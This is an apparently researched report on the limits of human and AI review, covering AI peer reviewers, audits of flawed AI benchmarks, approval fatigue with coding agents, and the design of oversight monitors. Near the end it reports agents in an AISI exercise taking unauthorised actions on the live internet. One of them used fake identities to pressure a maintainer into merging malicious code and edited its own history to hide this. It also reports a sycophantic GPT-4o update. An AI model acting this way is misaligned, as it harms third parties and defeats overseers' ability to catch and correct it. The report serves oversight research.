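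Newer models can match expert reviewers on some measures. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. The scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2 met all three standards with 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from those human reviewers.

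These percentages favour short, selective reviews. The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, and the human reviews averaged 8.8. At the rates above and these average lengths, a review by GPT-5.2 would contain about 2.5 good criticisms and one by a top-rated human about 4.2. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, although their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

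About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues absent from all the human reviews. But the AI reviewers also had 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share, including limited knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long documents, and exaggerating minor issues. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers rather than replace them.

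#### Planted errors for AI reviewers

Expert ratings can show whether a criticism is good, but not how many errors everyone missed. To measure missed errors, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved citations, numbers, mathematics or broader problems, such as a contradiction between a paper's methods and results. Twelve AI reviewers read both the altered papers and clean copies.

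The following detection rates are for astrophysics papers checked by reviewers given detailed instructions. Claude Code is an agent that can run code and fetch papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with tools and always looks up the cited papers.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
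| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 detected 81% of the errors in machine learning papers and Skepthical 77%, which was not a significant difference. Two small models tuned for reviewing found less than 3% in either field. The instructions also affected some models' results. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Gemini found 12% of the astrophysics errors instead of 37%, while GPT-5.5 found 61% either way. An organisation therefore can't assume that a published detection rate applies to its own AI reviewer, even if it uses the same model.

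The best rates in the AI audit are well above the roughly 30% of major errors that human reviewers found in the BMJ test, but the two tests used different errors. Many errors in the AI audit were local and checkable, such as a changed sign in an equation or percentages that added up to more than 100, rather than flaws in a study's methods.

AI models also planted the errors and judged whether the reviews had caught them. Zubeldia and colleagues compared their procedure with a human's judgement on only one paper. The AI judges were consistent with each other, but they could still have made the same mistakes. Skepthical's results need independent confirmation because its developers also designed the test.

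False alarm rates in this audit were below 10% for most systems on clean copies, but they may be higher on tasks that require more judgement. In the clinical study, the AI judge rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference ratings. A human reviewer who relied on that judge would spend much of their time on decisions that clinicians considered safe enough.

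An AI critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The *FindTheFlaws* datasets contain solutions in which experts have marked or described the actual errors, so researchers can test separately whether a critic recognises that a solution is flawed and whether it identifies the flaw. One set of programming problems consists of arguments that reach the correct verdict on the code but misidentify what is wrong with it. This distinction matters a great deal if the critic's explanation goes back to the AI that will revise the work, because a wrong explanation may lead that AI to leave the original error in place. It matters less if the loop simply discards rejected work.

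#### Whether different models share errors

In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers overlapped this much even though the three models came from different companies. This overlap matters because a panel of AI critics would be most useful if each one noticed different problems.

This is indirect evidence of a shared blind spot, because it measures what reviewers found rather than what they missed. The human reviewers may also have overlapped less because journal editors often choose people with different expertise. The limit of five criticisms could have led the AI reviewers to pick the same obvious problems.

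*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence, using questions with known answers. It reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

In the planted-error audit, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each missed at least 79% of citation errors in astrophysics papers, even with detailed instructions. Adding models would do little to fix this. If their misses were independent, the three together would still miss about 58%. Skepthical, which looked up the cited papers, missed 53% by itself. Its advantage disappeared on machine learning papers, where the other models seemed to know the literature better. Giving a critic access to the sources may therefore help most in fields the models know least about, where a human reviewer is also least likely to get a reliable second opinion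 from an AI system working from memory.

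## Audits of AI benchmarks that had passed several rounds of human review

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to measure what an AI model can do, marked with an answer key or automatic tests. Benchmarks are useful evidence about review loops because their makers often describe how people checked the questions, and other people later re-examine the same questions. A faulty question in a finished benchmark is an error that a known review missed. The auditors who report it may also be wrong, but many of these faults are easy to confirm once someone points them out.

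Benchmark errors also affect oversight directly. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. If a task's tests reject correct answers, a model looks less capable than it is. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4o solved 16% of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, but 33.2% of a version from which reviewers had removed faulty tasks. Part of that rise may come from an easier mix of tasks.

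### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a real software project and a report of a problem, and the model must write a code change that fixes the problem. Hidden tests check whether the change works. The tests come from the project developers' fix, so they can require things that aren't in the report.

OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench produced the Verified version in four steps:

1. OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks with great care and used them to test applicants. The 93 developers who took part all knew Python well.
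2. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on two points: how vague the description was, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions.
3. Only the worst of the three ratings counted. A single rating of 2 or 3 removed the task, and so did any other major problem.
4. OpenAI took 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the hardest as possible.

Under this strict rule, a single objection removed a task. The rule removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 539, so the final 500 included nearly all that passed.

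By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the slow progress was due to limits of the models or flaws in the tasks. The audit covered 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

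At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, had serious faults. In about 49, the tests depended on details of one particular solution. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests required a function named "get_annotation". The description never gave that name, so a working solution that used another would fail. In about 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the description left out. The original fix for one of these had fixed three bugs, but the description mentioned only the last.

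The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of all 500, which is a lower bound because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. If 5% of those were also faulty, the total would be about 20%.

The share of finished tasks that are faulty also differs from the escape rate, which is the share of faulty tasks that pass review. The 2024 reviewers removed about 1,160 tasks. If all of those were faulty and only 82 faulty tasks got through, the escape rate was 6.6%. The true rate is probably higher, since OpenAI thinks the filter removed some sound tasks and the audit may have missed some faulty ones. But even if the review had stopped 93% of the faulty tasks, one in six of the remaining tasks would have been faulty, because most of the original tasks were.

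The 2024 reviewers had been asked to look for this kind of fault, but finding it requires imagining correct solutions that differ from the original. A capable model's attempts marked as failed provide such solutions, which probably made the auditors' job easier.

It was also suspicious that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the software release that introduced the parameter, so it had apparently learned about the fix in training. A model can therefore pass a faulty test by recalling the original fix, even when the test would reject a valid solution to the stated problem.

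### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI responded by recommending a newer benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025), which has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 software projects. Deng and Da reported that people had verified every task and that each came with enough context to be solvable.

Within days of the recommendation, an outside user who had audited 100 random tasks with an AI model's help warned that this benchmark was worse. Many of its tests barely checked the intended feature, and some required the wrong behaviour. In one project, a bug had made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark used tests written before the fix, so correct code would fail.

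OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the project and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before reading the AI analysis.

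The first review found 200 broken tasks (27% of the public set), and the second found 249 (34%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it.

Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review covered them. The engineers probably also knew they were seeing only flagged tasks, which could have made them quicker to find fault. Mixing in 60 unflagged tasks would have helped with both problems. If the engineers had found no faults in those 60, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that the filter had missed at most about 22 broken tasks.

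The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. These tests let incomplete solutions pass, which makes a model look more capable than it is. An auditor who examines only failed attempts, as in the audit of SWE-bench Verified, is unlikely to find them.

Passing scores can mislead even when the tests are sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the records of past changes to the projects' code (commit histories).

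### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research institute, built it with more than 60 mathematicians. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), expert mathematicians checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and made sure the answer was hard to guess. Other experts then reviewed a random sample a second time.

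That second review suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correction. Later figures were very different:

| Basis of the figure | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|
| Second expert review of a random sample, 2024 | About 5% |
| Uncorrected errors known to Epoch AI at a later date | 2% |
| Epoch AI's cautious assumption at that date | 10% |
| Fatal errors flagged in an AI-assisted review, May 2026 | About a third |
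| Problems corrected or removed, June 2026 | 42% |

Epoch AI used the 10% assumption to estimate how many problems the models of the time could not yet solve. The May figure comes from *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, in which Epoch AI promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. After that review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Error rates were similar in the main set (43%) and the hardest tier (38%).

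The 42% is a share of the whole benchmark, so it needs no adjustment for selection. But it may include some minor errors, since the May notice counted only fatal ones.

The 2024 figure was so low because a second review measures only the errors that reviewers notice. If 42% of the problems already had errors and the second reviewers found errors in 5%, they noticed only about one error in eight. This estimate is rough because the collection changed after 2024, but such a low detection rate is plausible. The first reviewers would have removed the easy errors, and recalculating an answer could take a second reviewer as long as solving the problem.

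Models had already exposed a few of these errors by reading the questions literally. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one public problem was worded incorrectly and that several models had correctly answered it as written. A mathematician who knows what the author meant may not notice such an error. In January 2026, Epoch AI also found a fault in the grader for one of the hardest problems. Five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had in fact solved it.

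Epoch AI published only 12 of the 350 problems, so outside readers could do little to help find errors. In one of the first public examples, a reader found a formula that made no sense as written. He said it took five minutes to spot, but the examples had been online for four months. Keeping problems secret avoids the training-data contamination that was one of SWE-bench Verified's weaknesses, but it also means fewer people can notice mistakes.

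### Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. A question went to human review only if leading AI models had failed it. Specialists then reviewed it and suggested changes, and in a second round, reviewers and organisers decided whether to include it. Reviewers did not have to verify the question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

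In 2025, FutureHouse, a research laboratory that builds AI tools for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used an AI agent to search the literature for evidence about each answer, and human experts checked a sample of the agent's findings. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. In response, the benchmark's organisers ran their own review and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in these subjects. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an expert can disagree with an answer that no paper contradicts.

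Requiring models to fail can fill a benchmark with wrong answer keys. Let q be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and f the share of sound questions that the models fail. If the models always fail questions with a wrong key, the share of failed questions with a wrong key is

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

With q = 5% and f = 20%, this comes to 21%. A filter meant to select hard questions would then have roughly quadrupled the share of bad questions before any person read them.

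The same formula shows why failures become better evidence of a wrong key as models improve. If q stays at 5% and a stronger model fails only 2% of sound questions, 72% of its failures come from a wrong key. The pattern was even more extreme in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), where experts re-examined three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources. They blamed the benchmark or its grader in 148 of 152 audited cases, and the model in four. On two of the three benchmarks, the fault was usually in the automatic grader, which reviewers would miss if they checked only the questions and answers.

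The experts also examined the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and again found that most of the errors were in the benchmark itself. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47% to 79%. The audit method can account for part of such a gain. If auditors concentrate on the model's failures and exclude the questions they find faulty, they remove wrong answer keys that lowered the model's score but may leave in wrong keys that it happened to match.

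GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, had a more demanding review. An expert in the field answered each question, then saw the writer's answer and explanation and gave feedback. The writer revised the question, and a second expert answered the new version. The experts answered before they saw the writer's answer, so their first check was independent in the sense used for nurses' double checks.

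Experts agreed with the answer key on 65% of the questions, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts later recognised. The other 26% is not the key's error rate, because an expert can disagree with a correct answer. Many developers report scores on a subset of 198 questions, which the researchers chose largely because both experts had agreed with the key. A wrong answer would usually get into that subset only if both experts picked the same wrong option as the question's writer. Two experts guessing at random among four options would do so only 6% of the time, but experts who shared the writer's misconception would do so every time.

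### Directing reviewers to the likely errors

If most failures point to a faulty question, reviewers can save time by checking the failed questions first. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, using two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal language for exact statements. People had partly curated FOLIO. GPT-4 had written MALLS, whose makers described its 1,000 test items as human-checked.

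Two reviewers with training in logic first checked the translations for errors, each reviewing half of the items and then checking the other's half. They initially disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, and discussed these until they agreed. They concluded that 117 of 275 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS items were wrong. The MALLS items were the first 100 in the test set, not a random sample.

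The reviewers also examined 213 items from a third dataset, which instructors had validated with an automatic tool, and found no wrong translations. This makes it less likely that the reviewers were too strict with the other two datasets.

An automatic solver can also check FOLIO's labels, which mark each story's conclusion as true, false or unknown given the premises. The solver derives a label from the story's logical formulas, and the result differed from the published label 18% of the time. A mismatch proves that something is wrong even if no reviewer noticed it, but a person must still find out whether the fault lies in a formula, the label or an unstated assumption. The solver can't catch every error, because a badly translated premise doesn't change the label if the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

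Brunello and colleagues then had an AI model judge each translation as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and suggest a replacement where needed. Gemma, one of the models they tested, wrongly rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO translations. When people checked the most suspicious items first, they had to review about 20% of FOLIO to bring it to 90% accuracy. Without guidance, they would have had to review more than 76%.

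Better use of human attention can't explain all of that saving. A fifth of FOLIO is 55 items, so even if all of them had been wrong, fixing them would have raised accuracy only from 57.5% to about 77%. The rest must come from the AI's own replacements, which the method accepts for any of those items that nobody reviews. Many of the remaining errors are probably in translations that the AI had marked correct, which the method doesn't send for human review.

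### More review or a new signal

The FOLIO audit shows that finding errors in reviewed material doesn't always require a new kind of check. Its two reviewers found 117 wrong translations mainly by reading them carefully, as an earlier reviewer could have done. Repeating a check can evidently find many errors if the first one was light or the first reviewers lacked the right training. But FrontierMath's problems had already been through expert review, and a second expert review found few of the errors that AI-assisted review later helped to expose.

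For the coding benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of adding reviewers from the effect of knowing which tasks a model had failed. The auditors of SWE-bench Verified had at least six reviewers per task instead of three, but they also had a list of tasks that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI could have measured the effect of the extra reviewers by also giving them a random sample of the 500 tasks. The audit shows that a model's failures are a good place to look for faults, but not how many faults six engineers would have found without the list.

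*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a cleaner sequence, in which AI auditors read every item after people had finished. The dataset covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. People translated the mathematicians' statements by hand into a formal language that a computer can check, and reviewed the results. Claude Fable 5 then searched all 50 for mistakes, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and then Claude Fable 5 again.

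The AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal versions, and the researchers confirmed and fixed these mistakes before release. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem as stated was false. Those seven statements had appeared in a leading journal, and specialists could presumably supply the assumption without noticing that it was missing.

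A proof checker can verify a proof of a formal statement, but it can't tell whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. In this audit, AI models judged that better than the people who had just reviewed the statements. Nobody has reported another mistake in the 50 statements since their release, but the dataset is new, and the models may have missed some of the same errors as the people.

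Each of these signals also misses some kinds of error. Reviewers who check the questions a model fails can find a wrong answer key only if the model's answer differs from it. If the model has memorised the key, or reproduces the misconception behind it, its answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to look at the question again.

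## Human approval of agent actions and AI-written code in daily use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

An approval rate can't show whether users are paying attention. If 3% of an agent's proposals are bad, a user who reads everything and rejects exactly the bad ones approves 97%. A user who rejects 3% at random has the same approval rate but lets through nearly all of the bad ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing which proposals were bad.

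The 97% also leaves out decisions users no longer make. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

One explanation for high approval rates is approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop looking at them closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

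The prompts may also give users too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among those 80, the user approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script, so reading the prompt more carefully would not help much.

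Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. People can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't mean they are better at finding errors in plans. It does suggest that they don't approve everything out of habit.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To test users' attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because the displayed command was fake and never ran.

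Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, although the testers who answered that many prompts may have been more inclined to approve commands from the start. Testers might also have been more careful with their own files than they were in the test environment.

Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that judges an agent's actions before they run. The classifier blocked 89% of them, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

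A second check can add little, as these counts show. Testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. Adding the testers' check to the classifier's would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the combined rate would have been about 90.5%.

Anthropic published these results when it made the classifier the default for several plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also reported that, among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

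### Code review after output doubled

Checking an agent's actions is a separate task from checking the code it writes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an action may never appear in the finished code. A developer could review every line and still not know that the agent had read a password file.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a software company, using 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

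By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per person each month as in early 2025. There were also more developers, so the total was 3.1 times as many. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of earlier output:

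| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

On these figures, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated review expanded from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, so many of those without human review were still checked automatically. A careful reviewer may also have read a pull request and left no comment because they had nothing to add.

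Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging or closing than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments. The extra comments are a sign of engagement, according to He and colleagues. But the time after first review includes waiting, so the 20% increase doesn't show that anyone spent longer reading the code.

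#### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

The company's merge rate changed little, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it does not rule out less visible harms.

A merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the review that controls merging has become more lenient. A revert rate depends on how many changes are faulty and how many of those faults developers notice and undo. If 4% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If 8% are faulty and developers revert a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes left faulty triples from 2% to 6%. The decline in human review could plausibly cause such a drop in detection, though the study did not measure it.

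Developers may also repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6 with AI use, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones, and AI-written titles may have made fixes easier to identify. In a separate check, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after allowing for their general level of activity. This is mildly reassuring, but the check covered only the same developer's work over the next two weeks.

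### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that workload is not the only problem, because current agents also wear down the attention and skill people need to oversee them. They call this the "irony of automation", following the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that operators lose practice as machines do more of the work and are then least prepared to step in when the machines fail.

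As evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies after exposure to AI assistance, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite a study in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

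The first two studies are about people using AI to do a task, so their findings may not apply to people who approve an agent's actions. The third shows that developers take shortcuts, but not that they were more careful before they used agents. Anthropic's test supports the concern about attention within a session, but it isn't evidence about skills lost over months. The hypothesis that current agent design makes people worse overseers is therefore reasonable, but the evidence is stronger for loss of attention than for loss of skill.

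One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engines return results for people to evaluate, whereas agents ask people to authorise actions partway through a complicated plan. Still, there is some evidence of adaptation. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of answering every prompt, although these figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

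#### The case for keeping approval steps

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human overseers and support them better. One reason to keep people involved is that they know what they asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history. The user can judge whether it does better than any outside reviewer, human or AI.

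Review that catches only a small share of mistakes can also be worth the effort when a mistake would do serious harm, by the break-even reasoning described earlier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live production systems. These arguments support requiring approval for a few consequential actions, but not for every command.

### How many reviewers a team would need

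The number of reviewers a team needs depends on how many actions its agents take, what share of them go to review, and how long each review takes. If N agents each run for H hours a week and take A actions an hour, a share s goes to review, each review takes m minutes, and each reviewer can do W hours of careful review a week, the team needs

N × H × A × s × m / (60 × W) reviewers.

Suppose 20 developers each use one agent for 20 hours a week, the average Anthropic gives for Claude Code users. Assume also that each agent takes 60 actions an hour, that properly reviewing an action takes two minutes, and that a reviewer can spend 20 hours a week reviewing. Together, the agents take 24,000 actions a week.

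| Share sent to review | Actions reviewed per week | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 216 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2,400 | 80 | 4 |
| 41% | 9,840 | 328 | 16.4 |
| 100% | 24,000 | 800 | 40 |

Reviewing everything would take two full-time reviewers per developer, if full-time means 20 hours of review. If the company hired only five reviewers and still required approval for every action, the reviewers would have 15 seconds per action.

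*Beyond accuracy* tested eight configurations of one AI model on a classification task. The same confidence threshold would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs to human review, depending on the configuration. The task was unrelated to coding agents, but the result shows that a team can't predict its review workload from the threshold alone.

Even the 10% case may be too demanding. A reviewer working four hours a day would review 120 actions, and in Anthropic's test, detection had fallen to about 5% after 50 prompts. Spending two minutes on each action might prevent some of that decline, but the team would have to test this. The calculation also uses averages, so agents would have to wait whenever many requests arrived at once.

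### Remedies and what has been measured

#### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

The classifier has the most direct evidence behind it. Besides the test with planted commands, Anthropic ran an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the unauthorised ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Those cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

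When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals. This saves human attention. It may also mean that a larger share of the requests people see are dangerous, which should help reviewers catch them, because people miss targets more often when targets are rare.

Rejecting one action doesn't always prevent the outcome the user wanted to avoid. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents try alternative paths after a refusal, which can feel like overreach if the user objected to the aim and not just the method. Letting users explain a refusal could help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists existing tools that let users attach comments or edit an action before approving it.

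Another option is to ask people to approve a whole plan. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a series of individually approved operations can lead to an outcome nobody authorised. Reviewing a plan makes the intended outcome easier to see, but the agent may depart from it. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not how many harmful plans they stop. A second check of the finished work would catch some departures, but too late to prevent irreversible damage.

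#### Random audits and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend re-examining past decisions. Random audits would help to measure what gets through, but they would catch few rare errors. In the example above, if 10% of actions went to review, 21,600 a week would run without it. Auditing a random 1% of these would take about seven hours. If the auditors could recognise any harmful action they saw and found none, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.4% of the unreviewed actions were harmful, which would still allow roughly 300 harmful actions a week.

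Planted errors measure reviewers' attention more efficiently, because the team decides how many there are. Anthropic's experiment shows that this is practical for permission prompts, but it tested each person only once and did not examine whether regular planting makes people more careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss planted errors. They warn that such monitoring can become workplace surveillance, and that people may start to focus on scoring well. Reviewers could, for instance, learn to recognise the planted commands without getting better at judging real ones.

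They also recommend breaks, rotation, and asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's. For the last, they cite an experiment in which prompts to think first reduced overreliance on AI, although users may like such systems less. That experiment involved AI-assisted decisions, so the size of any benefit for people approving agent actions remains uncertain.

#### Evidence from outside the agent

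An agent's own explanation can make a dangerous action sound reasonable. Anthropic therefore shows its AI classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but withholds the agent's explanations and tool outputs. Adding these made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Anthropic did not test whether people also judge better without the agent's explanations.

People may need evidence other than the bare command, which is often hard to interpret. A prompt could show which files a command would delete, using a trial run outside the agent's control. For completed work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. This can expose a false summary even if the reviewer found it convincing, but only if the agent can't alter the log.

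## Case reports of human review that held and review that failed

### A maintainer refuses malicious code

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its tests had begun to act against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber security exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

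In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, had to review it. The agent used fake online identities to press for approval, and when someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. A member of the public who also suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

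The maintainer could read the code and block it without anyone else's agreement. That authority mattered because fake supporters make one opinion look like several, so a project that accepted changes after enough approvals would have been easier to fool.

AISI's own oversight was slower. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the exercise live. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could measure what the models could do. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

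AISI says that several of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that alert people stopped them, not a technical safeguard that would reliably hold against a more capable agent. If maintainers independently refuse 90% of malicious changes, an agent that approaches ten projects has a 65% chance of getting at least one change accepted. Maintainers with a long queue of AI-written proposals may also develop approval fatigue, which would lower their refusal rate. The real refusal rate is unknown, and one refusal in one attempt is statistically compatible with a rate as low as 5%.

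AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. It is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route, because faulty instructions in some runs had led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. An agent also broke the rules in runs with adequate instructions, so faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour. AISI cautions that a few events under unusual conditions cannot show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that it does not yet know when the agent understood that its targets were real.

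### A warning that did not stop a launch

OpenAI's testers also sensed a problem, but they lacked the maintainer's power to refuse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

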